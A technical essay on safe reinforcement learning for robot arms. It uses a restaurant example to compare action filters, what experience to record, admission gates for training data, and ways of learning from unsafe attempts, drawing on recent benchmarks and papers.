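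A learned model of how the world moves must also be trained on the executed action. If a filter cuts a proposed speed of 1.0 m/s to 0.3 m/s, the arm travels 3 centimetres in a tenth of a second. A model trained on the proposed speed would then wrongly predict 3 centimetres for an unfiltered command of 1.0 m/s. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) store the executed action with its outcome in the world model. During planning, their program looks up the safe action the filter would output for each proposal and credits that action's predicted result to the proposal in a temporary copy of the value table.

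### The benchmark of filters and records

Krasowski and colleagues compared the options in two simulated tasks: keeping a pendulum upright, and holding a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) at a fixed point in a vertical plane while random disturbances pushed it. They trained five learners with ten random seeds each. Two were versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common on-policy method, one choosing from a continuous range of actions and one from a fixed list. The other three, TD3, SAC and DQN, were off-policy.

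They tested replacement (with a random safe action or a backup controller's action), projection and masking. Masking lets the policy choose only among safe actions. For continuous actions, they implemented masking by scaling the full range of commands down to the safe range. If the restaurant arm could move at up to 1.2 m/s in either direction and only speeds up to 0.3 m/s were safe, a command of 1.0 m/s would become 0.25 m/s. Because this changes almost every action, they recorded the original command.

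All the filters used the same set of safe states, chosen so that from any state in the set, some action keeps the system in the set. None of the filtered learners violated the safety limits. Without a filter, three of the five quadrotor learners still had violation rates of 0.94 to 0.96 after training.

Replacement earned the most reward on average when all the learners used the proposed-action record. For the trained quadrotor policies, the five learners' published rewards average −0.18 with random replacement and −0.24 with projection, where values closer to zero are better. The filter changed about 8% of actions under replacement and 37% under projection. Krasowski and colleagues point out that projection puts the robot at the edge of what is safe, which often leaves it with very few safe actions at the next step.

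The choice of what to record mattered most for PPO. The next table gives the rewards of the trained quadrotor policies under random replacement and, in brackets, the share of actions the filter changed.

| Record | PPO, continuous | PPO, fixed list | TD3 | SAC | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.19 (12%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.05 (0%) |
| Proposed action with penalty | −0.28 (10%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.06 (0%) |
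| Executed action | −0.43 (86%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.07 (1%) |
| Both | −0.36 (41%) | −0.38 (32%) | −0.21 (6%) | −0.16 (5%) | −0.07 (0%) |

With the executed-action record, both versions of PPO learned policies that the filter had to correct in more than 80% of steps. The off-policy learners did about equally well with any record. The theory predicts this pattern, which is the clearest result in the benchmark.

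The penalty gave the best average performance during training with both replacement and projection, but nearly all of its advantage in the table comes from PPO. Recording the executed action worked somewhat better with projection, where it improved the results of all three off-policy learners. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that projection changes the proposed action less than random replacement does, so the policy is more likely to have chosen the executed action itself. They recommend using the penalty where possible, and recording the executed action only for off-policy learners.

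I would not assume that the filters rank the same way in a restaurant. In both tasks the goal lies well inside the safe region, so a robot that avoids triggering the filter also tends to do its job. But the arm has to fetch glasses next to people's hands. Thumm and colleagues found that projection did better than replacement in their navigation tasks, where the robot also had to pass close to obstacles.

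### When many proposals become one movement

If the filter caps the arm's speed at 0.3 m/s, proposals of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 m/s all produce the same movement. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, and analyse how it affects two ways of training with a projection filter.

A training program can treat the filter as part of the environment or as the last stage of the policy. In the first case, the critic scores proposed actions, as with the proposed-action record, and has to learn the filter's effect from the data. In the second, the critic scores only executed actions, and the program calculates how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed one. When the program estimates the value of the next state, it passes the next proposed action through the filter too, so untested actions don't inflate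 the estimate.

In principle, the best achievable result is the same either way. The two approaches even produce identical updates for learners that draw their actions at random from a distribution and use a critic that scores states without reference to actions. The approaches differ for policies that always propose the same action in a given state, such as those trained by TD3.

A TD3 policy improves by following the slope of the critic's estimate. If the filter is part of the environment, a perfect critic gives 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 m/s the same value, so the slope above 0.3 m/s is zero and the policy gets no signal to slow down. If the filter is part of the policy, the slope is the product

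(change in value per change in executed speed) × (change in executed speed per change in proposed speed).

Above the cap, the second factor is exactly zero. When the arm moves in several dimensions, the learning signal disappears only in the directions the projection removes. For example, the arm might still learn to reach further left but learn nothing about its speed.

Treating the filter as part of the policy therefore makes the problem worse. A learned critic always has some error, which can leave a slope for the policy to follow, but the filter produces the zero in the product however accurate the critic is.

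A penalty restores the missing signal. Markgraf and colleagues use

h = w · (distance between proposed and executed action)²,

where w is a weight. With w at 0.5, a proposal of 1.0 m/s costs 0.245 and one of 0.5 m/s costs 0.02, so slowing down helps even before the proposal is safe. They note that proportional penalties have often beaten constant ones, including in a hardware experiment with a quadrotor by Bejarano and colleagues in 2025.

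When the filter is part of the policy, an earlier remedy adds the distance between the proposed action and its replacement directly to the policy's training objective. This can bring a proposal down to 0.3 m/s but no further, because the distance is then zero. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates all future penalties. This critic can also train the arm to choose 0.2 m/s now if that avoids an intervention two steps later.

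The experiments used four simulated tasks: a pendulum, a quadrotor, navigation around three obstacles, and control of a building's battery and heat pump. Each result covers seven training runs. Without any remedy, TD3 did much better in three of the tasks when the filter was part of the environment. In the quadrotor task, for instance, its average return was −49 compared with −66. The pendulum results were close. With a remedy, at least one version with the filter inside the policy always matched or beat the penalised alternative, but these versions took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

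The penalty had uneven effects. With the filter in the environment and the heaviest penalty weight tested, TD3's interventions in the quadrotor task fell from 194 per episode to 46, and its return improved from −49 to −43. In the building task, interventions fell from 17 to none, but the return worsened from −16 to −21. In the navigation task, both got worse, with interventions rising from 84 to 97 and the return falling from −34 to −48. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the difficulty in navigation to a conflict between safety and the task, since an obstacle always stands between the robot and its goal. The restaurant arm faces the same conflict whenever a hand is near a glass, so a penalty that worked for the quadrotor could fail for the arm.

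### If the filter later comes off

An engineer might remove the filter to save computing time, or the filter might fail. The robot's behavior would then depend on what the policy learned to propose.

A policy trained on plain proposed-action records is the most worrying case. It may propose 1.0 m/s beside a guest's hand because, during training, the filter turned that proposal into a slow, safe reach. If it makes the same proposal without the filter, the arm moves at 1.0 m/s. The task policy in Recovery RL carries this risk too, since it trained alongside a recovery policy that replaced its unsafe actions.

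Executed-action records don't contain this false credit, but a value learner trained on them may also propose the fast reach, because its estimate of 0.9 for that reach was never tested. In imitation learning, by contrast, a policy that copies the executed action learns to move at 0.3 m/s by itself, which is what the engineer wants. But if the filter usually responded with an emergency stop, the policy would learn to freeze.

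Penalizing the policy for actions the filter replaces should make it less dangerous to remove the filter, because the penalty pushes the policy to propose actions the filter would accept. This can be far from complete. In the quadrotor task, the filter still intervened 46 times per episode when TD3 was trained with the penalty. The penalty also has no effect once proposals are just inside the filter's limit, so the policy may leave little margin for a guest who moves unexpectedly.

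Adding a filter late also causes a mismatch. Jin and colleagues point out that a policy trained without a filter will act less than optimally once one starts changing its actions. Adjusting a filter causes a mismatch too. If the restaurant raises the cap from 0.3 to 0.5 m/s, every old record that pairs a proposal of 1.0 m/s with the result of moving at 0.3 m/s becomes out of date. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' filter changes its threshold after each round of training, so records of proposed actions made with it could go out of date within a single training run.

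The simplest protection is to store both speeds in every transition, along with the version of the filter that was running. This adds a few numbers to each step and lets the training program build any of the four records later. After the cap changes, the executed speed and its outcome are still a true record of what the arm did.

Neither benchmark tested the trained policies without the filter. Their intervention counts are the closest substitute, but those need far more trials than the researchers ran. Krasowski and colleagues tested each trained quadrotor policy setup over 30 episodes. Even if a filter never intervened in 30 independent episodes, the policy could still need it in almost one episode in ten, at the usual 95% confidence level.

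## Criteria for admitting recorded experience

Ideally, the restaurant arm's admission gate would reject a record whenever training on it would make the arm more dangerous. Nobody can measure this effect for thousands of records a night, so engineers rely on proxies that are easier to measure.

### What a gate can measure

| Criterion | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logged violation | Whether the safety cost was ever positive | Near misses, and harm that nobody defined as a violation |
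| Force and speed limits | The highest force and speed in the record | A slow, gentle movement towards a guest's face |
| Task outcome | Whether the glass reached the trolley | A success that endangered somebody |
| Prediction error | The gap between what the robot's model predicted and what happened | A dangerous movement that went as predicted |
| Novelty | How much the record differs from earlier ones | A bad habit the arm has repeated for weeks |
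| Human takeover | Whether and when a person took the controls | A danger that nobody noticed in time |
| Label reliability | How often the labels agree with an independent check | Harmful behaviour with a correct label |

Many developers keep every record of a successful attempt and discard the rest. Luo and colleagues explain why this can stop working as the robot improves. More of its attempts pass, but they increasingly show things it can already do, so it learns less from each new record. A crude outcome check also becomes less useful. An early grasping policy mostly misses, so a sensor that detects whether the glass left the table separates successes from failures well. A later policy may lift every glass but crack some of them, and the sensor will pass those too.

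Prediction error and novelty are hard to use as criteria because a high value can be a reason to reject a record or to admit it. Suppose the arm's model predicts that a jug will rise 20 centimetres, and the camera shows it rising 5. The record is false if the camera has failed, but useful for correcting the model if the jug was full. The error is the same in both cases, so the gate needs a second measurement, such as the force on the arm's wrist, to distinguish them.

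Label reliability matters because most of the other criteria depend on labels. Based on experience with a faulty success checker, *SEAR* (2026) recommends never letting a checker written by the robot's own software decide when practice stops, unless an independent check confirms it. The same precaution makes sense for admission. Engineers can estimate a checker's error rate by having people review a random sample of the episodes it passed. If 10 of 200 reviewed episodes were wrongly passed, the estimated error rate is 5%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5% to 9%. A random sample may still miss tampering that affects only a few records.

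### Six thresholds joined by "and"

*EWAM* (Zhou and Miao, 2026) describes one of the few explicit admission gates for robot experience. Zhou and Miao freeze the weights of a large pretrained robot model and add smaller trainable parts that retrieve past experience, detect anomalies and correct actions. After each attempt, the gate admits the record only if it meets six conditions.

| Measurement | Condition for admission |
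|---|---|
| Safety score | At least 0.75 |
| Task score | At least 0.80 |
| Highest gripper force | At most 0.80 |
| Smoothness of the gripper's movement (SPARC) | At most −2.5 |
| Length of the gripper's path | At most 1.2 m |
| Time taken | At most 15 s |

Admitted records enter a memory, from which the robot retrieves the five most relevant to guide its next attempt. The training program also periodically updates the added parts, using only admitted records. The software quarantines refused records, logging them only for diagnosis.

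Because a record must meet every condition, a good score on one measurement can't make up for a bad score on another. An attempt that squeezes too hard is excluded no matter how quickly it finished, which is a sensible rule for safety. But each extra condition wrongly blocks some good records. If each of the six conditions passes 95% of good records, and their errors are independent, the gate admits only 74% of good records.

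The limits on time and path length could work against safety. If the restaurant arm waits for a child to move and then takes a longer path, it may take 16 seconds and travel 1.3 metres. The gate would reject that record but admit a quicker, more direct reach if its safety score was high enough. Zhou and Miao do not give formulas for the safety and task scores, so it is hard to tell how much protection the safety score offers.

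The smoothness condition seems to be reversed. SPARC (spectral arc length) is a negative number calculated from the frequencies in a movement's speed, and jerkier movements usually score lower. As printed, the condition would refuse a smooth movement that scored −2.0 and accept a jerky one that scored −4.0. This may be a misprint, but anyone copying the gate should first test it on movements they know to be smooth.

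Zhou and Miao also write that the filter uses the prediction error the robot records after each action, but none of the six conditions includes it. They use this error elsewhere, to trigger corrections during an attempt.

All the tests ran in simulation. On the main task, putting a banana in a bowl, the full system took 9.27 seconds on average, compared with 25.60 for the frozen model alone, and faults fell from 13.5 to 2.2 per attempt. Both succeeded every time. Zhou and Miao then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, but they never ran it with the gate switched off.

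The nearest variant did not accumulate any filtered experience, and it took 46.53 seconds. This suggests that the admitted records helped, but it is no evidence that refusing the others helped. The variant was also much slower than the frozen model with no additions, and Zhou and Miao do not explain why. They argue that filtering is necessary because refused records cannot update the system, but this only describes what the gate does. To test the claim, they would need to run the same system with every record admitted and compare the faults.

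Zhou and Miao chose the thresholds for two tasks that involve putting bananas into containers, and they warn that the values are not universal. For example, the full system's attempts at their third task, stacking blocks, averaged 28.6 seconds and 2.41 metres, so an average attempt would fail both limits.

### Does checking experience improve behaviour?

Better evidence comes from *PhysMem* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026), which studied a robot system that stores lessons without changing any network weights. The robot's planner is a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and produces text. The software adds lessons from earlier attempts to the planner's instructions. The gate therefore controls what enters a memory, so the results may not carry over to training data.

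The software groups similar attempts, successful or not, and a model drafts rules from each group, such as avoiding an action in a certain situation. Further attempts then test each rule. The software promotes a rule to long-term memory when its confidence reaches a threshold, typically 0.8, and at least three attempts support it. It discards a rule when its confidence is low and at least two attempts contradict it. Confidence depends on how the particular action turned out, so a good move still counts in an episode that later failed.

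In the main simulated test, an arm had to insert bricks in the right order. The easy, medium and hard versions used 2–3, 4–5 and 6–8 bricks. The table gives success rates over 100 episodes each.

| What the planner received | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 83% | 53% | 28% |
| Raw records of similar attempts | 48% | 23% | 8% |
| Rules without verification | 85% | 64% | 27% |
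| Verified rules | 89% | 76% | 39% |

The planner performed much worse with raw experience than with no memory. Li and colleagues think this is because situations never repeat exactly, so a move that worked once becomes a mistake when the bricks are arranged differently.

The gap between 23% and 76% on the medium task overstates the value of checking, because it combines two changes. Turning experience into rules raised the figure from 23% to 64%, and verification added the other 12 points. Verification also added 12 points on the hard task, where unverified rules were no better than no memory. With 100 episodes per figure, each 12-point difference is a little under two standard errors, so the evidence for verification is suggestive but not strong.

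Verified lessons can also become outdated. In a separate test, a real arm pushed balls around obstacles using rules learned with a football. With new kinds of ball, it succeeded 1 time in 10, the same as with no rules. When it could also learn from its attempts with the new balls, it succeeded 4 times in 10. A gate that checks a record only on admission would miss lessons that later become outdated.

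*RE-0* (2026) checks the training targets for robots that act by writing and running code. When the student model fails, a stronger teacher model suggests a correction for the situation the student got into, and the software tests in the environment whether the correction helps. Only corrections that pass become training targets, each weighted in proportion to its measured benefit.

This criterion is closer to what an engineer wants to know than any in the first table, because it measures the effect of a correction. But it requires comparing what happens with and without the correction. A simulator can return to the same moment and try both, whereas in a real restaurant nobody can exactly recreate the moment when a glass was on the edge of the table and a guest's hand was moving.

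Luo and colleagues report that RE-0 raised success on a simulated restacking task from 4 in 50 to 31 in 50, and that it succeeded 13 times in 20 on a real arm. These results come from the whole system, including the teacher's suggestions. The most relevant experiment here is an ablation on a lifting task, in which researchers removed the admission rule to measure its effect. Luo and colleagues mention this experiment but give no figures for it, so their review doesn't show how much the rule itself contributed.

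### Learning from when people take over

When a person takes over the controls, the intervention indicates a judgement about the robot's behaviour without a separate labelling step. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) describes a system called Sirius that uses these judgements. It sorts recorded steps into four classes: human demonstrations, human interventions, ordinary robot actions, and robot actions just before an intervention. Sirius gives the last class less weight in training because the person presumably had a reason to step in. It gives interventions more weight because they are rare and happen at critical moments.

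Sirius trains by imitation. If class c makes up a share P(c) of the data and the engineer wants it to have a share P*(c), each of its steps gets the weight

w(c) = P*(c) / P(c).

Suppose interventions make up 5% of the restaurant arm's data, and the movements just before them make up 4%. To raise the first share to 50% and cut the second to 0.4%, the engineer gives each intervention step a weight of 10 and each step just before an intervention a weight of 0.1. The training program multiplies each step's imitation error by its weight, so a step in the waiter's correction counts a hundred times as much as a step in the movement that made it necessary.

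The scheme depends on when the waiter reacts. If the software marks the two seconds before each takeover, but the waiter needs three seconds to notice a mistake and reach the controls, the first second of the mistake counts as ordinary behaviour. If the waiter is looking elsewhere, the whole mistake counts as ordinary behaviour. A waiter who takes over because the arm is slow will also lower the weight of careful movements, which could gradually teach the arm to rush.

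### Scoring demonstrations

Some recent methods ask how each demonstration affects the trained policy. They use influence functions, which estimate the effect of giving one training example slightly more weight, without retraining. For a training example z and a validation example v, the estimated benefit is proportional to

∇L(v)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L is the imitation error, ∇L is the direction of change in the network's weights that increases it fastest, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training error. A positive value means that giving z more weight in training should reduce the error on v.

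*Quality over Quantity* (2026) calculates this for each recorded state-action pair, using a small set of validation demonstrations of the desired behaviour. Each pair keeps its highest score across the validation examples, and the method combines these scores to select whole demonstrations. Taking the highest score can protect unusual but useful data. If only one validation example shows the arm working around a wheelchair, a demonstration that helps with that example can still score well, whereas averaging over all the examples would hide its value.

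*CUPID* (2025) instead estimates each demonstration's influence on the policy's expected return, or total reward, because low imitation error doesn't guarantee success. A robot makes a long series of decisions, and small errors can lead it into situations that no demonstration covers.

Neither score measures safety unless engineers build it in, for example by including the safety cost in the return or by adding demonstrations of careful work near people to the validation set.

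People can also check recordings by watching them. *From Video Review to Measurement* (Choghari, Sansone and colleagues, 2026) describes quality checks at Scale, a company that sells training data and is reporting on its own work. In one sample of 4,088 robot demonstrations, 292 (7.1%) failed the check. A program that passed every demonstration would have been right 92.9% of the time but caught none of the failures, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of a check.

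Choghari and colleagues first gave a vision-language model the rulebook and asked it to pass or reject each video. The model rejected too many good videos when it received them whole, and missed most of the failures when it received a few frames. It did better with narrow questions. For example, some videos looked normal until the picture turned green in the final frames, and the model could spot this once the software showed it those frames.

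For a separate collection of 9,145 first-person videos, the best checker was a much simpler statistical model that used 120 measurements, including blur, duration and hand position. On later videos it had not trained on, it ranked a random bad video below a random good one 80% of the time.

Some failures were much easier to catch than others. When the software approved the half of the videos it was most confident about, it missed 4% of those with badly positioned hands and 17% of those in which the person leaned on something for support. When it approved 70%, it missed 52% of the leaning cases. The hardest failures to catch were nonsensical demonstrations, such as spraying a knife instead of sharpening it, where the movement and lighting look normal. Dangerous behaviour near guests would probably be difficult too, since it depends on what everyone in the room is doing. Choghari and colleagues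 recommend that a person confirm every rejection.

### Most blocked episodes can be safe

Suppose the restaurant arm records 10,000 episodes, of which 2% are unsafe. A detector catches 95% of the unsafe episodes and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The gate then blocks 190 of the 200 unsafe episodes and admits the other 10. It also blocks 490 of the 9,800 safe episodes, so 72% of the 680 blocked episodes are safe.

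The gate cuts the unsafe share of the training data from 2% to about 0.1%. Losing 5% of the safe episodes seems acceptable if they resemble the ones that remain. At two minutes per blocked episode, human review takes almost 23 hours. Reducing the false-flag rate from 5% to 1% would block 98 safe episodes instead of 490 and cut the review to under ten hours.

But false blocks could easily be concentrated in rare situations. Suppose 300 of the safe episodes took place with a child at the table, and the detector flags 40% of them because children move in ways it has seldom seen. It blocks 120 of these episodes. If it flags 3.9% of the other safe episodes, its overall false-flag rate is still only 5%, even though the arm has lost two-fifths of its experience of working safely around children.

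Gates based on novelty or prediction error carry this risk because unusual situations produce high values. A time limit carries it too if the arm slows down around children. Choghari and colleagues report missed failures by type, but not which kinds of good video their checks rejected. A restaurant could measure the risk by having people label a random sample of episodes by situation, then comparing how often the gate blocks safe episodes in each situation.

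The 10 unsafe episodes that get through may also have something in common. If the detector can't recognise flinching, all 10 might show the arm frightening guests in the same way, and the robot is more likely to learn a habit from those than from 10 unrelated accidents.

### Episodes, segments or single steps?

Whole episodes are the simplest unit to admit or refuse, because outcome, duration and path length describe a complete attempt. However, refusing an episode also discards the good data in it. If the arm clears 20 glasses well but bumps someone's elbow once, all 20 examples are lost. Long episodes also give a detector more chances to make a mistake. If it checks 40 segments per episode and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, a rule that refuses any episode with a flag will block about a third of safe episodes, assuming the errors are independent.

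Refusing or reweighting segments of a recording keeps more of the data, but the software needs the start and end of each segment. *EgoRecovery* (2026), which teaches robots to recover from failures using human demonstrations, gives some evidence that these boundaries matter. Its full method recovered in 85% of cases. Removing one of its training signals, which represents the intended correction, lowered the rate to 65%, and also removing the mask that marks the corrective part of each recording lowered it to 55%. Simply mixing the human recoveries into the training data gave 71.2%.

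Selecting single transitions gives the finest control, but removing them can distort a critic's value estimates. Suppose the arm pushes a glass, which slides and then falls. If the gate rejects only the transition with the fall, it removes the only record of the harm. The critic's estimate for the push depends partly on its estimate for the sliding glass, and no remaining data corrects that estimate. The push may therefore keep a high value. Keeping the whole sequence and labelling the fall with a penalty would lower that value.

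Gaps in the recorded data are less of a problem for imitation learning, because the program can learn from each recorded state-action pair separately. Policies that output a series of movements at once still need unbroken stretches of data.

### Refusing records or giving them less weight

EWAM refuses a record completely, while Sirius and RE-0 adjust how much each record counts. Lower weights preserve some of the safe data that a detector flags by mistake, but they also admit some of the unsafe data. In the restaurant example, the training program could give the 680 flagged episodes a weight of 0.1 instead of refusing them. The 490 safe ones would then count as 49 full episodes, and the 190 unsafe ones would count as 19. Together with the 10 unsafe episodes that the detector missed, the unsafe data would have almost three times as much influence as under complete refusal. Lower weights are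 worth this added influence only if the flagged safe episodes contain situations that the arm rarely encounters.

A low weight also offers less protection than it may appear to, because it only reduces a record's influence relative to other records of similar situations. If a flagged episode is the only one that shows the arm beside a wheelchair, a large network may copy it closely even at a weight of 0.1, because no other record shows a different action there. Refusing the record is therefore safer when it shows an action the arm should never copy, while a lower weight suits actions that are merely clumsy or slow.

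Engineers may later find that a gate was wrong, so they need to trace its decisions. SEAR's design rules include recording where each memory came from, so that somebody can check it again. *RoboLineage* keeps structured records of robot attempts, reviews, dataset decisions and training runs. If a success checker was faulty, such records could help an engineer find the episodes it had passed and the policies trained on them. Deleting those episodes would not remove their effect from the policies, so the engineer would still have to retrain them or restore earlier versions.

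## Learning from unsafe experience without copying it

Suppose the restaurant arm has recorded 100 fast approaches to glasses near guests' hands, and 20 of them ended in a collision. An admission gate that catches 90% of collisions deletes 18 of those 20 records. Only 2 of the remaining 82 records show a collision, so fast approaches now seem to end in a collision 2.4% of the time instead of 20%.

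A safety critic trained on the remaining records would learn the lower figure. If the action filter refuses anything with an estimated risk above 5%, it would then permit a movement it would have blocked without the deletion. The reward critic would also be wrong. Suppose a fast delivery earns 1, a collision earns −10, and a slow approach never collides but earns only 0.5 because it takes longer. Fast approaches earn −1.2 on average across all the records but 0.73 in the filtered data, so the arm would learn to prefer them.

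Collecting more data doesn't help, because 1,000 approaches passed through the same gate would also show a rate of 2.4%. A better detector makes the estimate worse. If it caught every collision, the remaining data would show no collisions on fast approaches. Engineers who know the detection rate can correct for it by counting each remaining collision ten times, but the estimate then depends on only two collisions. The gate could easily have missed none or four, which would have made the corrected rate 0% or 33%.

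Deleting the collisions doesn't protect an imitation learner either. The 80 approaches that happened to end without a collision are still in the data, and if they show the same fast movement as the deleted ones, the policy will copy it and hit a guest about one time in five.

### Skills learned only from safe data

*SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022) describes a related problem in methods that extract reusable skills from recordings. These methods train a network to generate plausible actions for each situation, and a new policy learns by choosing among them. Because training makes the network more likely to generate the recorded actions, developers normally leave out unsafe recordings. But the network then has no examples of unsafe actions, and generative networks can assign high probability to data unlike anything they trained on. On held-out data from a grasping task, an earlier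 method called PARROT rated unsafe actions as likely.

SAFER trains on both kinds of recording. Leaving out a term that regularises the network, it maximises

log p(safe action) − λ · log p(unsafe action),

where λ sets how strongly training pushes unsafe actions down. Both probabilities depend on the current state and on a summary of recent states, from which the network can infer what is dangerous at the moment. A household robot can safely drop a sponge, for example, but not a cast-iron pot while cooking.

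SAFER gave unsafe actions much lower probability than PARROT did. On grasping tasks inspired by the game Operation, it also succeeded more often and violated safety less often than earlier skill-learning methods. SAFER differs from PARROT in two ways, its use of unsafe data and its summary of recent states, so comparing them can't show how much each contributed. SAFER also needs somebody to mark which recorded actions were unsafe.

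### Keeping failures in a separate buffer

Even if the gate deletes nothing, a learner may rarely train on its failures. If the arm's buffer holds a million transitions and 500 of them are collisions, only about one in eight random batches of 256 contains a collision. If the training program stores collisions in a separate buffer and draws 32 transitions from it for every batch, collisions make up 12.5% of the training data instead of 0.05%.

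Oversampling collisions raises the estimated risk, whereas deleting them lowers it. If half of the fast approaches in the batches are collisions, the critic learns a risk of 50%. Giving each collision a weight of 0.4 and each safe approach a weight of 1.6 brings the estimate back to 20%. The correction matters less when the outcome can be predicted from the recorded state, for instance when the hand was visibly moving towards the glass. The critic can then learn which approaches collide, however often it sees each kind.

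Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, split the buffer into safe and unsafe records because networks can forget dangers they no longer encounter. Their fallback controller also uses the unsafe records directly, by steering away from states that resemble them. The method had fewer catastrophes than the alternatives in simulated tasks. However, the closest alternative split its buffer the same way, so the split can't explain the difference between those two. Bharadhwaj and colleagues provide better evidence that failure records help. They put a thousand marked transitions in the buffer before training, after which all their methods failed less often.

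A buffer can also be split by which controller was active. Cai, Mao and Lebiere (2026), in *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments*, trained a four-legged robot while it walked through a forest. A learned controller drives while the robot is at least 1.2 metres from obstacles and its body is near its normal height. Otherwise, a conventional safety controller drives. Each controller's transitions go into a separate buffer, and every training batch draws on both buffers.

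The second buffer therefore contains recoveries, which are worth copying. The step on which the learned controller left the safe region stays in the first buffer, and the reward includes a penalty whenever the safety controller has to act. Near the limits, the robot also mixes its learned action with a weighted average of the safety controller's past actions:

action = (1 − η) · learned action + η · average safety action,

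where η rises towards 1 as the robot gets closer to the edge of the safe region.

In 20 learning trips, the robot never fell or hit anything, and it completed 19 of them. Three comparison systems each had nine or ten falls and collisions in 20 trips. The difference is large, but a robot that fell or crashed on 14% of trips would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making 20 trips without a fall or crash. In tests on a simulated vehicle, Cai and colleagues found that selecting records and mixing actions both increased the reward. They did not test the separate buffers alone.

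Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Replay For Safety*, oversample bad outcomes to make the policy cautious. Their program replays actions with highly variable rewards more often than others, and for those actions it replays the worst results so far. Suppose 20% of new fast approaches end in a collision. If half of the updates for fast approaches came from replayed collisions and the other half from new experience, the collision rate across those updates would be 60%.

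The value estimates provably still converge if the probability of replaying each record stabilizes, but they converge to the correct values for an altered world, where outcomes are as frequent as they are in the training updates. By the same reasoning, deleting records produces the right policy for a restaurant where fast approaches collide 2.4% of the time. The proof covers learners that keep a table of values, and the demonstrations used two grid worlds, so there is no guarantee for a neural network controlling an arm. Replaying the worst result also makes false records more harmful, since one wrongly logged collision could keep the arm away from a harmless movement for a long time.

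### Sending failures to the parts that predict

A failed reach is a bad example of what to do, but it is a perfectly good example of what happens when the arm reaches that way. Bi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Motus2*, build a training method for robot hands around this distinction. One network does three jobs. It proposes movements, predicts the video that would follow, and estimates how much progress the predicted result represents. Its training error is

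w_z · (video error) + λ_a · w_a · (action error) + λ_v · w_v · (progress error).

The λ terms are fixed weights, and the w terms switch each error on or off for each recording. The action error is on only for curated successes. Failed and clumsy attempts train the video prediction or the progress estimate. For these attempts, the network receives the recorded action as an input, so it learns what the action led to without learning to produce it.

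For a successful attempt, the progress target is a segment's length divided by the time remaining when the segment starts. If the arm clears a glass in 10 seconds, a two-second segment starting at second 4 has a target of 2/6, or 0.33. Failed attempts provide negative examples. To plan, the robot proposes several movements, predicts the result of each and chooses the one with the highest estimated progress. The scores can also be used to train the policy. A recorded collision can discourage a fast approach even though the policy never trained to copy that approach. But the score measures only progress on the task, so a restaurant would need a separate estimate of danger to guests.

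*Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) provides the clearest test of whether different learners need different data. It added 8,000 failed attempts at PushT, a block-pushing task, to the training data. The success rate of a policy that imitated everything fell from 15.1% to 13.6%. The success rate of a policy trained by reinforcement learning inside a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions, rose from 20.5% to 22.5% at its best. The changes are small and come from one task, but both are in the direction the theory predicts. Without the failures, the world model sometimes predicted success for noisy actions that would have failed, and the added data reduced this error.

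A single failure can also produce more data without further risk. After a robot fails, the method in *Fail2Progress* (2025) generates 20 varied simulated scenes based on the failure and uses them to retrain a model of what each of the robot's skills does. Retraining worked much better than leaving the model unchanged. Replanning with the old model helped only slightly, presumably because its predictions were still wrong.

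World models still predict failure poorly. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven of them on how policies fail, at what stage, and under which conditions success turns into failure, and found substantial gaps. Adding failures to the training data can also make a model too pessimistic. In one comparison in *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), retraining made the model less optimistic about failing actions, but also about successful ones. Checking only the failures would have overstated the improvement, because a model that always predicts failure would also pass that check.

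### Teaching the policy to recover

A policy that has copied only smooth successes may fail to recover from a mistake. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes a robot that failed to grasp a bowl and then carried its empty gripper to the plate as if it were holding the bowl. To learn to recover, the policy needs examples that start from a bad situation and end well.

*XPACE* (2026), from the robotics division of the carmaker XPENG, creates such examples with a world model. It uses real failures only to train the model's video prediction. Without them, the model can become biased towards predicting success even for wrong actions. To create an example, the program picks a moment in a successful recording and plans a detour in which one hand moves away for 8 or 16 frames and takes the same number to return. The world model generates the video for the detour, and the original recording supplies the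 rest of the task.

Some generated videos are poor, so the program checks them before adding them to the training data. The image at the end of the detour must match the original moment more closely than the image at the farthest point does, and the match must also exceed a fixed threshold. Three measures of image similarity must agree. The training clip leaves out the movement away and starts at the farthest point of the detour, so the policy learns only the correction.

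These recoveries make up 8% of the training mixture. The rest is data the policy had already trained on, which helps it keep its ordinary skills. Adding the recoveries improved task completion on a real humanoid robot. However, the synthetic detours are simple. Moving a hand back to where it was will not help the restaurant arm after it has tipped over a glass, so the policy would need other examples for that.

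### Labelling actions as good or bad

Another option is to train the policy on all the data, with an added input that marks which actions were good. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) does this with RECAP, a method developed at the company Physical Intelligence. People label each episode with its outcome, and a value network learns to predict how long the robot still needs to finish. Suppose the network predicts that the restaurant arm needs 20 more seconds. If the prediction is 15 seconds after the arm has moved for five, the movement was about as good as expected. If the arm has knocked something over and the prediction is now 40 seconds, the movement was much worse. The program turns this difference into a good-or-bad indicator and gives it to the policy as the extra input. The policy trains on both kinds of action, and afterwards the robot runs it with the indicator set to "good".

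The result is a policy that chooses action a with a probability proportional to

π(a) · p(good | a)^β,

where π is the policy that the data represent and β sets how strongly to favour good actions. RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours.

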